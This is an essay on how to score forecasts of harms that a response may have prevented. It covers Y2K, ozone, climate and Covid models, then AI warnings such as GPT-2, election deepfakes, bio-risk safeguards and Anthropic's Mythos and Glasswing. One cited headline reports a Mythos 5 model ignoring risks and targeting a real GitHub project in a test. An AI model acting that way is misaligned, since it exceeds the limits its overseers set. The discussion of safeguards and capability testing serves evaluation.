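Late starters also benefited from cheaper repairs. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business software, and experts expected the price to pass $4. But it fell to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, because programmers had built tools that did most of the work automatically. Early testing had also shown which equipment was safe to ignore. The Senate committee adds that many countries did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized, and that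 some simply set their clocks back.

Quiggin objects that this reply contradicts the original warnings, which said that every organization had to check huge numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't copy Italy and wait. His first objection is a good one against those who demanded a check of every microwave oven. In his second, he overlooks that somebody had to pay for the tools and patches before others could use them cheaply, and there would have been none to use if every country had waited.

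Italy was also a poor example of inaction, since it spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. Figures that Thomas quotes from the cooperation center put this at about $97 per telephone line, half the American figure of $195, although the United States had also spent heavily in earlier years. Bulgaria is a better test, although it also depended less on computers than Sweden did. Quiggin doubts this kind of explanation because countries with older computers should have had more two-digit dates. He is right that old machines were more likely to fail, but a country with fewer of them in its banks and power stations would have suffered less when they did.

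The quiet of 1999 is also weak evidence about the danger in 1995, before most of the repairs. Most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998, so the calm partly followed a response. Some faults also occurred before the new year. More than 70% of American companies said in surveys that they had already had Y2K faults, and in December 1999 faulty card machines disrupted thousands of British shops. Still, the calm is good evidence that little danger remained by late 1999. Columbia Engineering quotes Thomas himself as saying that he had grown confident by then because failures weren't multiplying.

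The cleanest comparison is on a much smaller scale. Some American shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade to its accounting program could not open its accounts. The Senate committee could not verify every incident on its list, but in these cases the users who skipped the repair had the failure it was meant to prevent. These failures were a nuisance, as Quiggin would have predicted.

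In *Y2K*, a post written 25 years after 1 January 2000, Quiggin agrees that repairs mattered for critical systems in large organizations, but he still objects to the spending on everything else. In 2005, he had attributed that spending to managers' fear of blame. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure, while one who recommended repairing everything was safe, because he could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

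### The ozone layer

The evidence for prevention is much stronger for the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, destroy ozone. Laboratory experiments and atmospheric measurements confirmed the mechanism. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, before governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, so the harm had already begun and nobody had to rely on a forecast alone.

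CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so researchers can't compare countries that regulated them with countries that didn't. They use models instead. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which governments never regulated ozone-destroying chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. That world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

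The chemistry in such a model is based on measurements, but the 3% annual growth in production, which doubles output about every 23 years, is an assumption about what manufacturers would have done. If companies had switched to other chemicals for their own reasons, the losses would have come later or been smaller. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that the treaty prevented serious damage than for the claim that it prevented a loss of exactly 67%.

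Observations of the atmosphere can test whether the treaty is working. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from climate science to do this. Each possible cause of recovery, such as fewer ozone-destroying chemicals, more greenhouse gases or chance variation in the weather, should change ozone in a different pattern across places and times. The researchers looked for these patterns in 15 years of measurements and concluded with 95% confidence that the ozone hole is recovering, and that the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals is the main reason.

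The timing of ozone's recovery will provide more evidence. A scientific panel that advises the treaty's members expects that, if the rules stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Quantifying ozone recovery*. If ozone stopped recovering while the chemicals kept declining, scientists would have to reconsider how much the treaty had achieved.

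### Three grades for prevention claims

A scorer can sort prevention claims into three grades. Every claim starts as undecided, because the absence of harm after a response is not evidence that the response prevented it.

| Grade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Supported | Investigators have confirmed the mechanism separately from the outcome. At least one of the other four tests also favors the claim, and none of the ways that test can mislead explains the result equally well. |
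| Undecided | People responded and the harm did not follow, but the tests are missing, conflict, or have another explanation that is just as good. |
| Contradicted | Comparable people escaped without responding or benefiting from anyone else's response, or the harm failed to appear when it should have come before the response, or a necessary step in the mechanism failed when investigators checked it. |

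As a rough guide, "supported" should mean the evidence is at least ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and "contradicted" should mean the reverse. In the example of theories A and B, one quiet case without a response gives a ratio of only about 1 to 5, which is not enough for "contradicted". Two independent cases give a ratio of about 1 to 23, which is enough. The probabilities are rarely this exact for real evidence, so the scorer should write down the reasons for each grade.

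The grade applies to harm of a particular size, so the scorer first has to settle what harm the response is supposed to have prevented. Claims about Y2K differ on this. One is that repairs prevented many faults, some of them in dangerous equipment. Tests with clocks set forward support this claim, as do the failures among users who skipped upgrades. Another is that repairs kept failing chips from bringing down power and transport. The evidence contradicts this claim, because hardly any of the chips had the fault.

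The evidence doesn't settle whether banks and government payment systems would have failed badly enough to cause a recession without the Y2K repairs. They ran old software with two-digit dates, but no large country left these systems unrepaired, and nobody knows how quickly staff could have fixed everything at once. The evidence does support the claim that the Montreal Protocol prevented serious further damage to the ozone layer, though estimates of how much damage it prevented depend on the model.

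## Estimating a score for the outcome nobody could observe

Even when the evidence supports a prevention claim, the forecaster has no score for her 70%. She forecast the chance of harm if nobody responded, and the scorer voided the forecast because people did respond. The scorer can still estimate the missing score in two ways. If the forecaster showed how she reached 70%, the scorer can apply the same reasoning to what people actually did and compare the resulting forecast with events. Otherwise, the scorer can ask judges how likely the harm would have been without the response.

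### Replacing the assumed emissions in climate projections

A climate projection combines a model of the atmosphere and oceans with an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people will emit. If the world warms less than projected, the model may be wrong, or people may have emitted less than the projection assumed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated the two explanations for 17 projections made between 1970 and 2001.

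They compared how much warming each old model produced for a given amount of forcing, rather than rerunning the models. Forcing is the change that gases and other influences make to the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming because it assumed that forcing would rise by 1.5 units, but forcing rose by only 1 unit and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The projection would be 50% too high, but the model would be right about how the climate responds to forcing, because the projected and actual warming both come to 0.6°C per unit.

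Hausfather and colleagues first compared projected and observed warming over time, ignoring the assumptions about emissions. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten passed, four had too much warming and three had too little. When they allowed for the actual forcing, 14 passed. Five projections went from failing to passing, and one went the other way.

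They also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than a forecast of no warming. The table gives the scores for four of the five projections that changed most.

| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
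| Hansen 1988, Scenario C (low emissions) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

In 1988, James Hansen of NASA published warming projections that critics of climate science often cite. Scenario B, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mostly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model's own error was roughly 21%, which is within the margin of uncertainty. Halocarbons include the CFCs that governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol, so those restrictions probably explain part of the overestimate. The scorer does not have to prove that a treaty lowered emissions, because the correction is the same whatever the reason.

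The correction can also count against a forecaster. Mitchell's projection matched the observed warming almost perfectly, but only because two errors cancelled out. It ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made its climate too sensitive, and it left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. A scorer who corrected only the projections that had missed would not have found these errors.

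Average skill was 0.69 on both measures, so allowing for actual forcing did not make the 17 projections more accurate as a group. More of them passed partly because estimates of forcing are uncertain, which widens the margin for a pass. The method also works badly when the assumed emissions are very different from the real ones. In Scenario C, forcing stops rising after 2000, but the world keeps warming because the oceans are still responding to earlier forcing, so the model appears to produce too much warming per unit of forcing.

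### Choosing the Covid-19 scenarios that came closest

Epidemiologists faced a harder version of this problem, because people changed their behavior from month to month and the virus changed too. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined projections from four to nine research teams in each round. The teams projected weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths under four scenarios, such as high or low vaccination combined with a more or less contagious variant. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) scored the 14 rounds that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022.

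The researchers chose which scenarios to score by comparing the assumptions with events, without looking at how well the projections had done. First they dropped every week after an unanticipated variant came to cause more than half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. Scenarios lasted 22 weeks on average before such a variant arrived. Then they kept the scenario whose assumptions about vaccination and the virus were closest to the real figures, or two if they could not tell which was closer. This left 292 combinations of scenario and week, 31% of the total.

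If the models had been well calibrated, 95% of outcomes would have fallen within their 95% intervals. For the combined projections, the figure was between 78% and 80%, depending on the outcome. For a typical single model, it was only about 40%. The combined projections were also 39% to 58% better than assuming that current levels would continue, but they showed an increase in only 24% of the periods when cases, hospitalizations or deaths were rising.

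The scenarios with the most realistic assumptions made the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario scored better despite having less realistic assumptions or being overtaken by a new variant, so its errors must have partly cancelled out, as Mitchell's did. The models did worst on the Delta wave of 2021, even though the scenarios had allowed for a variant about as contagious as Delta. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behavior when cases were low.

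A scorer of AI warnings would have trouble measuring the response to them, as Howerton and colleagues did with compliance. In the early rounds, the scenarios differed in how far people would comply with restrictions such as masks and distancing. The researchers found no data good enough to tell which assumption was right, so they had to treat all of them as realistic. They think rerunning the models with the real figures might be a better check than choosing the closest scenario.

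### Which AI forecasts could be rerun

To rerun a forecast, a scorer needs a model that turns assumptions about people's actions into a probability or a quantity. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of AI time horizons nearly meet this requirement because a published model produced them. If a government restricted chip sales, a scorer could enter the slower growth in computing power and compare the new curve with real progress. But that model forecasts only how fast AI improves. No similar model produced the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which AIs kill almost everyone, so nobody can enter a new safety law and calculate how much less likely that ending becomes.

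In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI-enabled epidemics, experts gave separate probabilities with and without safeguards, so a scorer can use the probability for whichever condition came true. If companies adopted only half the safeguards, though, the scorer would have no formula for working out what the experts would have said. AI companies reportedly expected a catastrophic cyberattack within 6 to 12 months, but that forecast came with neither a model nor a probability.

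The model can be simple. Suppose our forecaster got her 70% by assuming that criminals would make six serious attempts in two years, each with an 18% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.82⁶, or about 70%. The power companies then add safeguards, and professional testers who attack copies of the companies' systems find that each attempt now has a 3% chance of success. Rerunning the model with that figure gives a forecast of 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%, which scores 0.03 when no attack succeeds.

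That score is weak evidence, since someone who thought the danger was small would have scored even better. The inputs are more informative because investigators can check them separately. If the testers also find that an attack on an unprotected system succeeds 18% of the time, that supports part of her reasoning. If police find that criminals made only two serious attempts, not the six she assumed, her model gives a 33% chance of harm without safeguards, and her 70% was too high. She could reply that the safeguards discouraged the other four attempts, but she would need evidence for that too. The 3% must also come from tests. A scorer who chose it because no attack had succeeded would be assuming that the safeguards worked.

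### Partial credit for a no-response forecast

For a forecast without a model, a scorer can ask judges to estimate w, the chance that the harm would have occurred without the response. If the forecast was p, its estimated Brier score is

w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p².

The first part is the score she would get if the harm had occurred, weighted by how likely the judges think that was. The second part does the same for no harm. At p = 0.7 the formula simplifies to 0.49 − 0.40w.

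| Judged chance of harm without the response (w) | Score for a 70% forecast | Score for a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

A forecaster who gave the harm a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.49, the same as for an ordinary miss, if the judges are sure that the harm would not have occurred without the intervention. If they are sure that it would have occurred, she gets 0.09, the same as if it had. She beats someone who said 30% only if the judges think the harm was more likely than not to have occurred without the intervention.

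The formula can also be written as (p − w)² + w(1 − w). The second term is the same for every forecaster, so whoever is closer to w gets the better score. Judges can therefore sometimes settle a dispute without agreeing on w. The earlier forecaster put the risk without a response at 50%, and her rival put it at 2%. She gets the better score whenever w is above the midpoint of 26%, so two judges who put w at 40% and 80% would both score her ahead of her rival.

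When no harm has occurred, w is the probability that the prevention claim is true. In the example of theories A and B, w was 34%. A 70% forecast would then score about 0.35 and a 30% forecast about 0.23. So a forecaster can get some credit for a danger that may have been real and still score worse than someone less alarmed.

The scorer also has to apply the formula when people respond and the harm happens anyway. In those cases w is close to 1, unless the response itself might have caused the harm. Leaving these cases out would make accurate forecasters look alarmist. Under theory A, the harm is 80% likely without a response, but among the cases where people respond and no harm follows, it would have happened in only 75%.

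### Why an unconditional forecast gets no partial credit

An unconditional forecast already accounts for efforts to prevent the harm, so the scorer uses what actually happened. If the forecaster said that an attack was 70% likely, all things considered, and no attack happened, she scores 0.49 even if every judge is certain that the safeguards prevented one.

Giving partial credit here would also reward her for publishing the wrong number. Suppose she thinks that an attack is 70% likely if companies don't respond and 10% likely if they do, and that they are 80% likely to respond. Her honest unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70%, or 22%. Suppose also that whenever companies respond, the scorer replaces the outcome with the judges' estimate of how likely the attack would have been without a response, and that she expects the judges to say 70%, as she does. She then expects to be scored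 against a 70% chance of an attack whether or not companies respond, so her best expected score comes from publishing 70%, more than three times her honest forecast.

### Asking judges what would have happened

The simplest way to estimate w is to give several panels the same evidence and have them work separately. They should not know what the forecaster predicted, since her number could influence theirs. If three panels answer 30%, 35% and 45%, a forecast of 30% scores better than one of 70% whichever answer the scorer uses. If two panels answer 20% and 80%, the scorer should report that the comparison is undecided instead of averaging them to 50%.

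The question needs careful wording, because people are more likely to take precautions when the danger looks greater. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by asking what would happen if a government immediately introduced a policy, such as a mask order, and everything else stayed the same. Judges of the AI forecast could consider a world that was the same as ours until the end of June 2027, but in which the companies added no safeguards after that.

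Panels also need a reason to do the work and answer honestly. A flat fee pays the same for a guess as for a week of research, and some judges may want to help or hurt the case for regulating AI. The usual solution is to pay for accuracy, but here there is no outcome to check their answers against. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding people by comparing their answers with one another's.

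### Rewarding judges for predicting other judges

Reciprocal scoring is one of these methods. The organizer recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to try to estimate the true answer, her best strategy is to do the same.

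Karger and colleagues admit that this can go wrong. In one of their examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group will always do the research, and think that careful research leads everyone to the same answer, doing the research is their best way to win.

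Another problem is that a judge who has read an obscure report may ignore it because the other team probably hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams don't help when the information is secret. An employee who knows that her AI company stopped a serious attack would have no reason to raise her estimate, because the other team cannot know about it.

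In their first study, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities about two weeks ahead, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the group matching the superforecasters was as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the third group. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

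Lehmann objects that this study did not test the method as designed. The participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, rather than those of a team like their own. They probably expected the superforecasters' answers to be close to the truth, and the researchers were rewarding the superforecasters for real accuracy. The study shows that people work hard to match a reliable source, but not what happens when two teams have only each other to match.

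The second study came closer to estimating w. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Some rankings also fit later research. The forecasters expected that banning only large gatherings would do relatively little, and a study of European regions found the same. But they rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked.

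In a survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though the average difference was only about 15%. Karger and colleagues suggest using the method to settle old arguments about what would have happened if leaders had chosen differently, which is the kind of question raised by a claim that harm was prevented.

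### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the missing outcome, and the organizer pays the earlier participants according to how much they moved the market toward it.

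If the last forecast is r, a participant who changed the market's forecast from a to b receives

r × log(b ÷ a) + (1 − r) × log((1 − b) ÷ (1 − a)).

This applies the partial-credit idea to the logarithmic scoring rule, with r in place of w. Suppose a judge raises the estimate from 40% to 60%. She gains about 0.16 (using natural logarithms) if the last forecast is 70%, and loses the same amount if it is 30%.

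The last participant's forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because she has seen what everyone else thinks. But someone near the end might try to mislead her by pushing the market toward an extreme. Participants who agree on 99% score better than participants who agree on 60%, because there is less uncertainty left to penalize. To prevent this, the organizer pays the last few participants a flat fee. Everyone before them knows that several people with information of their own will forecast later and correct a false forecast. If the organizer wants about 40 people to earn scores and ten to receive the flat fee, the market should have a 1 in 50 chance of closing after each forecast.

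Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, each participant does best by being honest too, provided that enough people forecast after her. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves the forecast and nobody earns anything from the score. The proof assumes that participants reason perfectly, start with the same beliefs, and each have some evidence of their own, with errors unrelated to everyone else's. The last assumption would fail if most judges of a prevention claim had read the same few reports from AI companies.

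The paper contains no experiments, and its authors call for them. Related methods have done badly in practice. Lehmann describes a test of one such method, peer prediction, in which players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People paid a flat fee were more honest. That game was unusually easy to manipulate, but Lehmann concludes that the evidence for most of these methods is too weak to recommend them yet.

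### When judges agree and are wrong

All these methods reward agreement, but judges can agree on something false. The forecasters in the second reciprocal scoring study had excellent records and ranked the policies similarly. In August 2020, with more than half the year's data available, their median forecast for US Covid-19 deaths that year was 280,000, but the actual number was about 379,000. That error was visible because officials counted the deaths, whereas an equally large error in their estimates of lives saved would have gone unnoticed.

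Adding judges reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a company announces that its safeguards stopped a plan to black out a city, and 50 judges read the announcement and put w at about 80%. If the company exaggerated, all 50 are wrong for the same reason. A scoring method based on agreement would reward them and penalize a judge who doubted the company and said 20%.

This matters for AI because forecasters who are good at predicting one another tend to be less worried about it. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and to predict one another's answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' answers put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while the worst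 fifth put it at 7%. Among the experts, the best fifth put it at 1.1% and the worst fifth at 32%.

The first group may have understood the arguments better, or people with common opinions may find it easier to guess what others think. The tournament's early results do not settle which explanation is right, but they are a reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated how fast AI would improve. Paying such a group to agree about w could produce a confident consensus based on the same mistake.

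A scorer can reduce this danger by including questions whose answers can be checked. Lehmann notes that ordinary scoring rules still reward honesty as long as each answer has some chance of being checked, even a small one. Judges could estimate how often criminals would break into hospitals without a safeguard, knowing that a trial will test a few of the hospitals. No one can check whether a blackout would have happened if every company had done nothing, so the scorer can only look at how well the same judges did on the hospitals and decide how much that indicates about their estimates for blackouts.

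## AI warnings and the harms that did not follow

Some AI warnings are now old enough for a scorer to look for evidence about the danger itself instead of asking a panel. When a predicted harm does not appear, the AI system may never have been able to cause it, or people may have contained a capable system with safeguards or by limiting access. The system may also have been freely available and done little damage anyway. A prevention claim is true only if people contained a real danger, so much of the scorer's work is finding out what the system could do.

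### GPT-2 and automated fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company withheld the full model, citing worries about "malicious applications of the technology" such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It gave no probability or date for these harms. Over the next nine months it released increasingly large versions, ending with the full model in November.

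When OpenAI released the full-sized GPT-2 in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay does not explain this well, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. No wave of fake news followed OpenAI's release either. This contradicts the claim that withholding GPT-2 prevented mass deception, although OpenAI did not make that claim when it released the model.

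GPT-2 was capable of harm. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave its text an average credibility of about 7 out of 10. But people who wanted to spread lies in 2019 could already write them easily, and GPT-2 did not supply the accounts and audience they also needed. In 2022 OpenAI described how people had misused GPT-3, a more capable successor. OpenAI had worried most about political disinformation, but the cases it found included spam for dubious medical products.

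A scorer should separate the 2019 warning's general point, that people would use AI to write spam and propaganda, from its suggestion that GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish. The worry about GPT-2 looks wrong, but the general point came true. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns from using its models, though the models had not helped any of them gain much of an audience.

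### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024, with national elections due that year in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The accompanying report warned that false content "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments", and that AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce. This warning is hard to score because "may" gives no probability, and people will always disagree about whether a government's legitimacy has suffered.

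AI tools could already produce election fakes. That same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. In February, the US communications regulator declared AI voices in unsolicited automated calls illegal, and 20 technology companies agreed to work on detecting and labeling deceptive election fakes. Meta later estimated that its image generator had rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the US election.

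In December 2024 Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. It added that its existing policies had been enough to reduce the risk, a modest claim of prevention. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offered a different explanation. They reviewed 78 political uses of AI that WIRED had collected from that year's elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

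The refusals probably prevented very little. People whose requests Meta's generator refused could use an openly available image model or, from August, the chatbot Grok, which put few limits on pictures of politicians. Fakes that mattered were still rare, so the evidence contradicts the claim that refusals held back a flood of them. The evidence doesn't settle Meta's broader claim. Both the removal and labeling of fakes and months of press warnings may have limited how far fakes spread, but these effects are hard to separate from a lack of interest in deepfakes among voters. These grades apply only to 2024, because the tools have improved since.

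### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already help with some of the steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces", enabling many more people to attempt a large-scale attack, unless companies and governments put suitable guardrails in place. His warning had a condition and a rough deadline, between July 2025 and July 2026, but no numerical probability. He was forecasting what AI would be able to do, so he could be right even if no attack followed.

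AI companies responded near the start of that period. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against this kind of misuse. The company said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took similar precautions with a new product in July.

No large biological attack followed, but that is almost no evidence either way. Even if the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey were exactly right about how much safeguards reduce the risk, a year without an epidemic would be less than 1% more likely with the safeguards than without them.

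The capability is easier to check. AI gave the novices in the Active Site trial no clear advantage, even with some of the guardrails off. But the trial did not cover experts, and companies have since released much stronger models.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, in an exercise where participants, some of them experts on viruses that infect bacteria, used it to work on research scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas.

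Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second, more serious threshold for biological risk. The blogger agrees, but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have counted as reaching it. Unless the company specifies that result, a later reader can't tell whether the danger stayed below the threshold or the company moved the threshold.

The evidence suggests that AI had not filled in all the missing pieces by mid-2026, so Amodei's warning was probably too early, though he warned only of a "substantial risk," which this outcome does not disprove. Anthropic presented its protections as a precaution and did not claim that they had stopped an attack. Such a claim would be graded undecided, because the models may have been too weak to need safeguards, but the tests cannot rule out that a filter blocked a skilled person.

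### Claude Mythos Preview and the unrepaired flaws

Anthropic's next major warning was about an ability that outsiders could see in use. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access so they could fix their own software first. The next day, Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos won’t solve the cybersecurity crisis* (2026) described this as a race to strengthen defenses before "inevitable attacks cripple the world" and compared it to Y2K.

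Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, warns that if someone released a similarly capable model without strong safeguards, attacking flawed software would soon be "dramatically cheaper and easier", even for people with little skill. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds that cyberattacks "could occur much more often" in that case. Both are no-response forecasts, and neither gives a probability or a deadline. Semafor dropped the condition and presented the attacks as inevitable, so a scorer who worked from press coverage would grade Anthropic for a prediction it did not make.

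Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Some repaired theirs quickly, including Mozilla, which fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, but Anthropic gave no total for repairs by all the partners. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75 (14%).

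The gap is much wider when the count includes every suspected flaw the search found. The table combines figures from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, with two counts by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, taken from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

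| Date in 2026 | Suspected open-source flaws found | Reported to maintainers, not yet fixed | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,499 | 97 | 0.4% |
| September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 | 0.8% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 | 0.6% |

Garrity took the later figures from Anthropic's public list of flaws. In September the company's dashboard showed 421 repairs, about twice as many as the list, and he could not reconcile the two. Even 421 is only 1.6% of the flaws the model had found. Human labor limits the pace of repairs, because somebody has to confirm each flaw, report it and write the repair. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down.

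Many of the suspected flaws also turned out to be minor or imaginary. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He judged that 19 of those were not security flaws. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, as does Anthropic.

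Similar models spread over the summer. Kumari (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models in June and lifted the restrictions by June 30. Anthropic could then release one of them, Fable 5, more widely, while access to Mythos 5 stayed limited. In the later 5.2 versions, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The public therefore got the capability with the safeguards the warning had called for.

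Attackers did benefit from AI in the meantime. In July a researcher used an off-the-shelf OpenAI model to find a critical weakness in WordPress, software that runs a large share of the world's websites. He said nobody could have done it in 10 hours without AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. WordPress forced automatic updates onto its users' sites, but by August 19 attackers around the world were exploiting the weakness, according to *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation* (2026), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote for its clients. These attacks show that AI can uncover a flaw that criminals then use, but not whether attacks as a whole became more frequent, as Anthropic had forecast.

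The flaws that Glasswing itself made public have caused little trouble so far, and Garrity wrote in November that "almost none are being exploited". That could be because the repairs worked or because the flaws were never very useful to criminals. Anthropic has kept most of its findings secret, so criminals who lack a comparable model may not know about them. If so, secrecy and limited access are protecting the software, and that protection will fade as other models become as capable.

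In these updates Anthropic claimed to have prevented one crime, but not a wave of attacks. It said Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email account. The attempt was already under way, so the danger was real, but the bank's other checks might have caught it. The claim can't be settled without the bank's records.

The larger claim needs a separate grade for each response. The evidence contradicts the idea that open-source repairs have kept attackers out so far, because maintainers have fixed so few of the flaws the model found. The effect of the partners' repairs is undecided until the partners publish how many flaws they fixed. The effect of withholding the model is also undecided and depends on whether Mythos Preview could do more than its rivals. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that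 it was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding it achieved little. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

### PHP2Shell and the websites nobody repaired

An October 2026 scare over PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, is better evidence of what happens to people who do not respond. The security companies Calif and Wiz had found a pair of flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a site. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help find the flaws and develop working attacks. A consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) adds that a human decided where to look. The case therefore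 tests whether a flaw that AI helped to find leads to mass break-ins. It is weaker evidence about criminals who use AI, because the forecasts of harm did not depend on criminals using it.

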